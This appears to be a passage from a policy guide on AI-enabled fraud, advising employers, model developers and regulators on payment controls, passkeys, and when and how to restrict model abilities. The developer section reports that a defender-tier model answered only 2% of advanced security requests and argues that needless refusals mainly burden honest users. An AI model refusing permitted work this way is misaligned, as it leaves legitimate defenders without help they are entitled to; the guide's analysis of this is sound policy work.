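Next, the employer should assume that an intruder already controls one computer on its network, and work out whether the intruder could send a payment or change the payroll. If so, it should require separate approval for those actions before extending passkeys to the remaining staff. If not, it can move on to removing old systems from the internet, installing fixes faster and extending phishing-resistant sign-in to everyone. A small firm without security staff will usually do better to pay for a well-maintained payroll service than to run its own.

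#### For a model developer

A developer should make this decision separately for each ability that fraudsters might want:

1. Test whether a downloadable model can already do the job about as well. If it can, stricter refusals will mostly inconvenience honest users, and the developer should put more effort into monitoring accounts and sharing what it finds with banks and platforms.
2. If no downloadable model can, restrict the ability as narrowly as possible. Warn the organisations that will have to defend against it, and agree on similar limits with the few other developers that have it.
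3. Check that approved defenders get help they can use. In tests reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI's specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work. The model available to defenders at the lower level of access answered 2%, hardly more than the 1.5% for the standard version.
4. Repeat the first test whenever a strong open-weight model appears.

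#### For a regulator

A regulator should first identify which organisation could prevent each kind of loss most cheaply, and whether it pays when it fails. If a bank, phone company or platform could have stopped a fraud but loses nothing, refund rules or legal duties will probably achieve more than advice.

For sign-in, the regulator should set one deadline for all firms of the same kind, so criminals can't switch to the slowest firms, and require them to offer an alternative to customers who can't use passkeys. For payments, it should make firms publish how many legitimate payments they delay as well as how much fraud they stop.

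The regulator should press developers hardest on abilities that only a few models have, and apply the same limits to all of those models. The effect of refusals depends most on how often fraudsters switch to another model. To measure this, the regulator could ask police and banks to record which AI tools they find in fraud investigations and whether a model had refused to help. Any limit on models should have a review date, and the regulator should be willing to drop it once criminals can download a model with the same ability.
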